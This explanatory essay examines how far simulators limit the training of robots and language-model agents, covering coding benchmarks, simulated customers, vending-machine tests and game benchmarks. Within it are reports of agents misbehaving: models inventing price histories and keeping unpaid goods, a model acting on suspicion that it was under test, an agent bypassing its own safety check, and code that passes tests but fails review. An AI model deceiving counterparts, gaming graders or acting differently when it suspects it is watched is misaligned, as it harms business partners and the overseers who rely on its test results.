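The roboticist Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that simulation can remove the need for real data. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that experience an agent creates "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". A robot can learn things from a hand-built simulator that no robot has recorded, because the simulator contains what its engineers know about physics, whereas a learned simulator contains what was in its recordings. On this view, replacing hand-built simulators with learned ones moves the shortage from simulators back to real data.

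Information theory supports the central claim. Let $W$ stand for how the world works, $D$ for the recordings and $X$ for the experience that a model trained on $D$ generates. If $X$ depends on the world only through $D$, then

$$I(W;X) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds however large the model is and however long it runs. If no recording shows how a wet towel differs from a dry one, and nothing else in the data implies it, a billion simulated attempts won't reveal it.

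But an agent can have all the information it needs and still lack the skill. The rules of Go fully specify the game, yet AlphaZero had to play millions of games to become good at it. Levine accepts this, and says that self-generated experience is useful for rehearsing and for considering what would have happened otherwise. For example, Dreamer 4 practiced inside its model without new recordings and succeeded more often than the policy that only imitated people, with larger gains for harder items.

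Comparing alternatives is useful because a recording shows only the result of the action someone took. A model trained on many recordings can predict the results of several actions from the same moment. It can also combine things from different recordings, such as one person's way of gripping a jug and another's way of pouring. Levine points out that an agent can compare options without simulating them, for example with a network that directly estimates the reward each will lead to. The comparison is useful only if it is right, and a model that predicts success for near misses will get it wrong when a robot most needs to tell two grasps apart.

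Patel asked why robots can't learn from simulators as well as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots know they will have to fly a real aircraft, so they practise what will matter there. A policy trained only on simulated reward isn't trained for the real task, so it will learn the simulator's quirks along with everything else. The humanoid that learned to make a box jump into its hand is consistent with this. Levine expects models with a strong foundation of real data to learn more from simulated practice. He thinks the best synthetic experience will come from learned models, because they can capture finer details than a person could write down.

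So Levine is right that the information has to come from somewhere, but a learned simulator can change what kind of data is needed. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of their *Minecraft* model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. By two standard measures of picture accuracy, the model gained 85% and 100% as much from those actions as it did from the actions for all the video. When the actions covered only the game's ordinary landscape, the model still got most of the benefit in two other realms that look different. If this carries over to robots, most of the training data could be ordinary video, which is plentiful, and only a small part would have to come from robots. It may not carry over, though, because robots differ in their bodies and motors, while *Minecraft* has the same controls everywhere, and because video doesn't record how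 hard a hand is squeezing.

A single task can also require only a modest amount of data. Amigo and colleagues needed 4 to 21 hours of recordings per task, far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years, although each resulting policy can do only the task it was trained for. Practice in simulation helped them decide what to record. Their humanoid's policies steered the robot into situations where the model was wrong, and running those policies on the real robot for 4.4 hours produced the data to correct it. All the new information came from the real robot, but without the simulated practice the researchers would have had to find the model's errors by hand.

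## Do agents that work on computers and with people face the same limit?

Robots have few recordings to learn from, but agents built on language models start with an enormous supply of text. The model first learns to predict the text of books, websites, manuals and computer code, which teaches it something about what invoices look like and how annoyed customers write. The agent then practices by reinforcement learning in training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copied website or code repository, where the agent attempts tasks and a grader scores the results.

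An agent built on a language model therefore has less to learn in simulation. The sprinting humanoid had to learn everything about running there, whereas a language model can already do many tasks some of the time. This existing ability reduces the practice the agent needs, as the 25 demonstrations of hammering did, and gives it some preparation for situations that its training environments leave out.

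### How developers build a training environment

Most environments have four parts: a task, a starting state, a set of tools and a grader. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems based on faults that programmers had already fixed in real open-source software. The starting state is the code before the fix, and the task is the original description of the fault. The agent has tools to read and edit files and run commands. According to the research group Epoch AI, the grader then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. The first set failed before the real fix and should now pass. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that the agent hasn't broken anything those tests cover. SWE-bench Verified is a test for finished models, but developers can train on tasks built the same way.

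In a simulation, an agent that deals with people also needs someone to talk to. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has a rulebook, a database of bookings or orders, and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the correct final version and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

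Running the simulated workplace takes little computing power, because a database or a code repository is ordinary software. The agent takes much more, because a large model has to read and write pages of text on every attempt. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. That figure is for everyday use, but training also requires this kind of computing on every attempt.

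The other large cost is skilled labour. Someone has to write each task, prepare its starting state and build a grader that an agent can't satisfy by cheating. Programmers had already done much of this work in open-source projects, which keep years of bug reports, fixes and tests, but law firms' old contracts don't come with such tests.

### Where the simulator is the real thing

Much computer work takes place inside programs, and a copy of a program behaves like the original. The simulated transition function is therefore the same as the real one, as it is in Go. This makes the error $e$ in the simulation lemma zero, so simulator error cannot build up, however long the task takes.

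Formal mathematics works the same way. In the proof-checking language Lean, the state is a list of statements that remain to be proved. The agent proposes a proof step, and Lean either rejects it or updates the list. When the list is empty, the agent has proved the theorem. A mathematician who later checks the proof runs the same program that the agent practised with. However, if someone stated the theorem incorrectly in Lean, even a valid proof proves the wrong statement. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving.

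Progress in these fields has been very fast, as the argument about simulators predicts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

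That explanation is about grading, though, not simulation. Code and proofs have both advantages, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

To separate the two, one can measure an agent's success rate $\psi$ in the simulator ($s$) or in reality ($r$), and have either the automatic grader or the people who need the work decide what counts as success. The total gap then splits into two parts:

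$$\psi_s^{\text{auto}} - \psi_r^{\text{people}} = \big(\psi_s^{\text{auto}} - \psi_r^{\text{auto}}\big) + \big(\psi_r^{\text{auto}} - \psi_r^{\text{people}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the part due to the simulator, and the second is the part due to the grader.

In SWE-bench Verified, the first bracket should be close to zero because the agent edits real code and the tests run that code. METR (2026) measured the second bracket. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%.

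Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't properly fix the fault.

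Part of this gap exists because the environment leaves out the comments a programmer would get on a poor change before trying again. Each model had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

Automatic tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed in some way. METR's reviewers examined fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 faults, and found a valid fix for only one of those faults. In this benchmark, lenient grading is evidently the larger problem.

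Training only on tests doesn't reward a model for writing code that other people can read. No improvement in how the software runs would fix that. Developers would have to change the reward, perhaps by having experienced programmers or another model review the code.

### Requests in Chinese, tools in English

Even if a simulated tool responds exactly as the real one does, the requests an agent receives in real use may differ from those in the simulation. Liu and colleagues, who apply the four-part division of the sim-to-real gap to language-model agents, cite an example from an earlier study of users who write in different languages. A user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent understands the request and chooses the right tool, but enters the city's name in Chinese characters. The call fails because the tool accepts only English names.

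The table gives the share of requests on which each model made an error.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models were almost certainly trained on far more Chinese than Igbo, yet they all made fewer errors in Igbo. This supports the view that they failed at filling in the form, not at understanding the request.

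This is an observation gap, because the tools are the same and only the users' messages have changed. The other three gaps, in action, transition and reward, occur here too. Real workplaces offer many overlapping tools, some with misleading names, which makes choosing an action harder. Real services time out or return incomplete answers, so the transitions differ from those in a training environment where every call succeeds. Liu and colleagues report that the largest drops in performance come from changes to the reward, such as hidden fees.

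They recommend domain randomisation, the technique OpenAI used to prepare its robot hand for a real cube. It should be easy to apply here, because a developer can translate the requests into 20 languages, or make a simulated tool fail one time in ten, without measuring physical properties such as friction. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how much such training would help. But these failures mostly involve situations that the training environments left out, so more varied environments could fix them without a more accurate model of the world.

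### Customers played by language models

People are much harder to simulate than a tool that times out. Zhou and colleagues tested how well language models imitate people by replacing the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 real people recruited online. These participants played the same customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent and the same automatic grader. The only difference was who played the customer, so the experiment measures the first bracketed term in the equation.

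The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and 77.8% when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was one of 31 models tested, and the agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which suggests that the simulated customers were easier to deal with.

| Share of the customer's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
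| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all their details at once. A real customer may ask for help with "a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to find out which Sarah and which order. And simulated customers can't give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. An agent can't learn from such a customer how to tell that a sale is about to be lost.

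Unrealistic behaviour doesn't always produce a wrong success rate, however. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each band $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in the band, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and each $\hat p$ is a success rate. The average difference was 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the customer, and 0.081 between different groups of real people. GPT-4o's style was among the least human, but it predicted the agent's success rate in each band almost as well as another group of people would have. GPT-5.1 is more capable and wrote more like a real customer, but its average difference was larger, at 0.172.

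The bias can also work against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

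Researchers disagree about how to make simulated users more realistic. One approach is to train a model on real conversations so that it writes like a user and not like an assistant. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues did this and found that the more realistic users substantially lowered the apparent performance of assistants. Zhou and colleagues tested a model of this kind, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with real people. But they attributed this to the model's difficulty in following the instructions for its role, since it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that makes tasks harder isn't necessarily more realistic. Describing real customers' habits to GPT-5-mini also failed to make it more realistic overall. Some habits became more human, but its score for overall resemblance to real users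 fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Developers now use simulated users in training as well as testing, so errors in the simulation can affect what agents learn. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions. If that happens in training, the agent is rewarded for a conversation that should have gone differently. The agent also gets no practice in asking for an order number if every simulated customer volunteers one.

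Still, the drop from 77.8% to 63.6% is small compared with that of the *Breakout* agent, which lost all its skill when it saw the game through a camera. GPT-5.2 was trained on a vast amount of human writing before it dealt with any simulated customers, and that probably prepared it for short, vague or irritable messages.

The grader in τ-bench may be a bigger problem than the simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues asked the real people in their study whether the agent had succeeded. People said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that the grader passed, and that it had succeeded in 70.6% of those the grader failed. Combined with the grader's 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that about 68% of people thought the agent had succeeded. The two overall rates are close, but the grader and the person disagreed about nearly half of the conversations. The second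 bracket in the equation is therefore small on average, but an agent in training learns from each conversation separately, and this kind of reward would contain almost no information about whether the customer was happy.

But customers aren't always the best judges of an agent's work. A passenger will be happy to get a refund even if the airline's rules forbid it. A good grader would have to weigh the company's rules against the customer's experience, which takes judgment that comparing databases can't provide.

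### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs both simulated and real shops. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average scores in September 2026 of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

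Andon Labs has also let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start real businesses online. In early December 2026, its *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 of these businesses, including a printer of funeral programmes and a seller of Christmas novelties. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten of them had sold nothing.

One reason for the difference is that the simulation supplies the customers. Each product in Vending-Bench has a usual level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers react to price. A common formula built from three such numbers is

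$$q = q_0\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $q_0$ is the usual level of sales, $p_0$ the reference price and $\varepsilon$ the elasticity. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by about 17%. An agent can do well by finding good prices and cheap suppliers, because $q_0$ is never zero. For a new website, $q_0$ is zero until the owner persuades somebody to visit.

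But this isn't a fair test of the simulator's accuracy. A real vending machine has people walking past it, and starting a company is harder than running one. The web businesses were also new, while the simulated ones had a full year.

Real shops run by AI agents have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an agent called Mona that ran a café in Stockholm and was doing well two weeks after opening. Novelty may have drawn customers in, but it didn't at another AI-run shop in San Francisco, where a visitor found no customers and heavy losses, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom talked an agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live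 fish. An agent that practises running a shop only in simulators where a formula determines demand gets no practice at refusing, because no customer tries to persuade it.

Simulated businesses can also reward behavior that would hurt a real one. In Andon Labs' September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering. If the simulation leaves out these consequences, the agents benefit from its errors, much as the robotic fish did when it fluttered its tail.

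Language-model agents may recognise that they are in a simulation, a difficulty that robots don't have. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model remembered reading the research paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But because it suspected a test, its low score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. A simulator for such an agent has to be convincing as well as accurate, or the agent will practise for a test instead of for real work.

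### Skills that nobody simulated

Kinniment and colleagues report some evidence that poor simulators of people and offices aren't a hard limit on agents. They would be if agents could do only what their environments covered, but models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The models are still much weaker at these tasks. When they had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

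These gains could have several causes. Practice on programming may teach general habits, such as planning and checking one's work, that help with other tasks. The models may have learned more from text before they practised. Or developers may have built new environments in which a language model grades the work. METR tests finished models, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Only the first would mean that skill carries over from simulated tasks to tasks that weren't simulated.

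Coding agents succeed much more often at some kinds of computer work than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they finish the company's own research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, the estimated success rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are computer work, so having an exact copy of the software is not enough. Code that serves users may be harder because it has to work inside large systems under live traffic, which a repository with a set of tests doesn't reproduce.

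An agent that completes just under half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a time horizon of roughly two to four hours, far below the 27 hours that METR measured on tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. By this measure, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The true ratios could be much smaller, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability and some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

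Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. OpenAI's review of coding benchmarks fits this explanation. Programmers write bug reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and much of what an agent needs to know may be missing from them. An environment could include a colleague who answers questions, but that would again require simulating a person.

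Yet the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. It doubled in seven months, and the tasks were work that people needed done, not tests designed for agents. OpenAI may have built training environments that resemble its own research, which would explain part of the rise. But such fast improvement would be hard to explain if agents could do well only at jobs that a simulator had fully reproduced.

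## How much of the limit lies in the learning algorithms?

An agent that trains and plays in the same video game has a perfect simulator. If it still plays badly, the cause must be something other than simulator inaccuracy, such as the learning algorithm or the agent's memory. Games therefore show how much of the limit would remain if every simulator were exact.

### Games that agents now win

*NetHack* is a dungeon game in which a player whose character dies has to start again from the beginning. Language models used to play it badly. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, on a scale from 0% at the start to 100% for winning, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. Both models played the game itself, not an approximation of it, so simulator accuracy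 can't explain the difference.

In January, Kenny believed a model could win only with software carefully built by hand to present the game and manage the model's notes. Astra wrote that software itself, including helper programs for the tedious parts. It also had access to the game's source code, so the win doesn't show how fast a newcomer could learn from play alone.

In October four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat *Minecraft* on its Easy setting by killing the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that it took them 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They had iron tools within 14 minutes, but they needed 13 hours in the dragon's realm to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. The agents controlled their characters through a standard programming library, so they didn't have to learn to steer from pictures as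 Dreamer 4 did.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, gives the best comparison with people. The games show the player a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal. The score depends on both finishing and the number of actions used. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

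ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games to see how quickly people learn them, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency. Astra's efficiency came partly from computing power, since it could think at length between moves. The run cost $17,332 for the full set, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried.

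Some games remain hard for AI even when the simulator is not the limit. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, the leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest (Chen 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). A better simulator could not raise the 20% figure, because the game's rules are already exact.

### The same model with a better memory

The newer models may have won because of better algorithms, more computing power or new training environments, and their developers publish too little to tell which. Experiments that keep the model fixed are more informative.

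GPT-5.6 Sol scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI looked for the cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed its long history so it could keep playing without losing track. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

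ARC Prize now reports scores with two kinds of harness, the software that passes the screen to a model and returns its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. The other also keeps the model's reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with later ones that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
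|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* with a harness called Schema. It makes the model work out which cells form objects and write the game's rules as a program. The model checks this program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they gave the model another run with more reasoning on games where it scored below 80, and kept the better result. Even so, the large gain came without any change to the network or the games.

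Frontier models aren't essential either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% for a system that uses an openly available model on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about each game with short bursts of actions, then records the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Its network doesn't change during a game.

An agent can write down a lesson and still ignore it. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 playing *NetHack* repeatedly and improving its own tools. Praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. The agent wrote a program that refuses risky prayers, then bypassed it by typing the keys directly, and died with a score of 576. It then added a rule to pray only through the program. In a later example, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered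 and reached a score of 25,822. But in some later runs, the agent still bypassed the program and died.

### Twenty billion steps from scratch

These agents had been trained on text about games before they played any. An agent trained from scratch learns far more slowly. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports training a small network with PPO on *Craftax*, a game inspired by *NetHack* that rewards 67 achievements. After 20 billion steps, which would take a person pressing two keys a second more than 300 years, the policy earned 71% of the maximum reward.

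Cornelisse first measured how far random play gets in 1,000 episodes. The random player entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of them, or about once every 250 episodes, and never unlocked most achievements. The agent has to learn the easy achievements first, which brings others within reach.

Suppose a reward requires ten particular actions in a row, and the agent has ten options at each step. Random play succeeds on average once in $10^{10}$ attempts. If an earlier reward has already taught the agent the first five actions, it needs only about $10^5$ attempts to find the rest.

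The algorithm also has to identify which earlier actions led to a reward, in episodes that can last 100,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts about 1/22,000 as much as an immediate one. Making armour early may save the agent's life much later, but training gives that benefit almost no weight.

### Would better environments do more?

Environments may come to limit progress towards general intelligence more than algorithms do, according to an argument from 2020. As learning algorithms become more powerful and general-purpose, what a network learns comes to depend mostly on what its environment rewards. For example, training on chess and Go produced programs that could only play those games, although people had once thought the games tested general intelligence.

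Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would steer a capable learner towards general intelligence, while under the "hard paths" hypothesis few would, and most learners would get stuck with narrow skills. Human evolution doesn't show which is right, because only a species that had become intelligent could ask the question. Suppose other animals had as many neurons as people, without needing extra energy, and a hundred million years to evolve. If most of them still never developed science, our ancestors' surroundings must have been unusual, perhaps because they combined rare advantages such as large social groups, skilled hands and a long childhood for learning.

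Critics replied that the lack of a simulator was never what held AI back at Go. They added that researchers in 2020 already had plenty of games their algorithms couldn't master, so more games would hardly have helped. Defenders of the argument answered that a hard environment isn't necessarily a useful one. They proposed a thought experiment in which researchers have algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power. If the researchers still wouldn't know what to train on to get general intelligence, the defenders argued, then environments are the bottleneck.

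Language models have since made both positions harder to hold in their original form. Text taught them a very wide range of skills without anyone designing it to, which supports the argument for easy paths. But developers then had to add practice in purpose-built training environments. The critics also have fewer unsolved games to point to. ARC-AGI-3 lasted eight months, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize is already preparing its successor.

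Models that have mastered such games still fall short of the standard expected of human staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. This result would follow from the 2020 argument if puzzle games reward only part of what office work needs, though poor memory or unclear instructions could also explain it.

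The 2020 argument is about coverage, meaning the choice of worlds to practise in, so none of this makes accuracy the main problem. An agent trained in a Go simulator learns only Go, even though the simulator is exact, while an agent trained in a crude world that rewards careful reasoning might learn much more.

### How a better algorithm replaces a simulator

Whether an agent can practise in reality depends mostly on how long that would take. If a skill needs $N$ steps, and $m$ robots each take $f$ steps a second, the time is

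$$T = \frac{N}{f\,m}.$$

At 20 steps a second, one robot would take about 32 years to complete 20 billion steps. A thousand robots could do it in 12 days, but someone would have to pay for them and repair the damage. Smith and colleagues' four-legged robot needed only 20,000 steps, which take one robot 17 minutes. When a robot can learn in so few steps, a simulator is convenient but no longer indispensable.

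One way to reduce $N$ is to learn more from each step. PPO uses a batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, because its calculations assume that the data came from roughly the current policy. Other algorithms store their experience and reuse it many times. This takes more computation per step, which is worthwhile when each step wears the robot.

An agent can also build a model of the world from its own experience and practise in it. DreamerV3 does this, which helps explain why it needed only a fifth of PPO's steps to control the rover better. Schema does the same with programs instead of a neural network. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze, combat and patrol movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra could write its own simulator from a small number of moves, so nobody had to supply one.

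ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In such a game, an agent that sees a door open once can write down an exact rule. An agent learns much less from one attempt to grip a wet glass, because the next attempt may go differently for reasons that cameras don't capture.

### Practice on real robots

Robots have learned several difficult jobs without a simulator. In 2024 Levine's group at the University of California, Berkeley, described a method called HIL-SERL, for tasks such as inserting computer memory into a circuit board or fitting a timing belt:

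1. A person records some demonstrations.
2. A network learns to recognise success from camera images, which provides the reward.
3. The robot practises, and a person takes over briefly when it is about to go wrong.
4. The learning algorithm stores the demonstrations, corrections and robot's own attempts, and learns from all of them repeatedly.

Most of these tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, after which the robots succeeded almost every time. Policies that only imitated people succeeded about half as often. The tasks are the contact-heavy kind that physics engines handle worst. But each policy learned only one task in one workplace, with a person standing by.

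Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a general-purpose robot policy in November 2025. Its method, Recap, trains a network to estimate how close the robot is to finishing a task. It then labels actions as good if they bring the robot closer to success than expected, and bad if they set it back. The policy trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and in use it is given the "good" label as an input, so it can learn from failures without copying them. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled the work the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures.

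Such methods need a policy that already succeeds sometimes. Levine argues that prior knowledge now provides one. Language and vision models give a robot what he calls common sense, the ability to guess what might happen without experiencing it. Levine told Patel that a robot that knows what a "slippery floor" sign means doesn't have to fall to learn caution. He adds that nobody would let a five-year-old learn to drive, and that a 16-year-old learner has had many years to learn about the world.

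A robot's prior knowledge also makes people's help more useful. While working on π0.5, Levine's colleagues found that they could improve the robot by telling it the next step in words, such as "put the cup in the sink." With a less capable policy, someone would have had to steer the robot's arms.

Levine expects robots to improve as they work, because many household mistakes, such as a badly folded shirt, are easy to see and fix. This reasoning doesn't extend to driving, where a single mistake can kill someone, so the case for simulated practice is stronger there. Learning on the job is also still new. Levine says in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations.

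Learning algorithms account for only part of this. A robot that learns a task in an hour, with little new experience, may be relying on earlier training on millions of images. Low sample efficiency can therefore come from a lack of prior knowledge as well as from a weakness in the algorithm.

### Two kinds of progress

Benchmarks may be steering researchers away from algorithms that could learn in the real world. *Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) separates two aims that papers often confuse. One is to find the best policy for a particular simulator, for instance to assess the design of a water-treatment plant. The other is to find out how an algorithm would learn after deployment, using the simulator as a stand-in for the real world, much like Jiang's "vibe simulator".

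Rewinding the simulator, running a thousand copies at once, and trying several actions from the same state are options only when the aim is to solve the simulator, not when an agent has to keep learning on the job. The two aims also need different scores. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learning curve that rises and then falls. That is a good result for someone solving a simulator, who can save the policy at its best, but a bad one for an agent learning on the job, because every poor action has real consequences.

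Many popular algorithms, such as PQN, are designed to run on parallel copies of a simulated environment, in PQN's case up to 1,024. Vandergrift and colleagues ran PQN on a small game with 128 copies and then with one to show what can go wrong. A team that picks PQN for its speed in simulation may lose that advantage as it moves towards a single real plant.

Training in simulation and then deploying the result is a third case, which the paper sets aside. A team doing this has to solve a simulator, so parallel algorithms suit it well. But if researchers mostly improve algorithms that depend on thousands of copies of a simulator, slow learning on real machines is partly a result of what they chose to work on, and doesn't show that agents will always need simulators.

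A company with a thousand robots has something similar to parallel copies, because all the robots can help train one policy. But the company can't reset a robot and its surroundings to an earlier state, such as the moment before the robot dropped a cup.

### The case for real experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating people can't take an agent far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of useful human data is running out. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which can improve as the agent does.

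They also want agents to learn over months or years, whereas today's assistants mostly handle one short conversation at a time. They want rewards to come from measurable results. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate instead of a rater's opinion of its advice. This addresses both the grading problem and the simulation problem, because the consequences come from the real world.

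Their proposal allows for simulators. It includes agents that use learned world models to predict the consequences of their actions, and one of its main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, practised mathematics in Lean, where a proof that passes is a real proof. The essay makes a good case that agents need feedback that doesn't depend on human judgement, but an example from mathematics can't show that they can get it quickly enough in other fields. If an assistant's advice takes a year to improve someone's health, the assistant receives one result per patient per year. Even a very efficient algorithm would need many patients, and some of them would receive bad advice while it learned.

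### Varying the simulator and the algorithm separately

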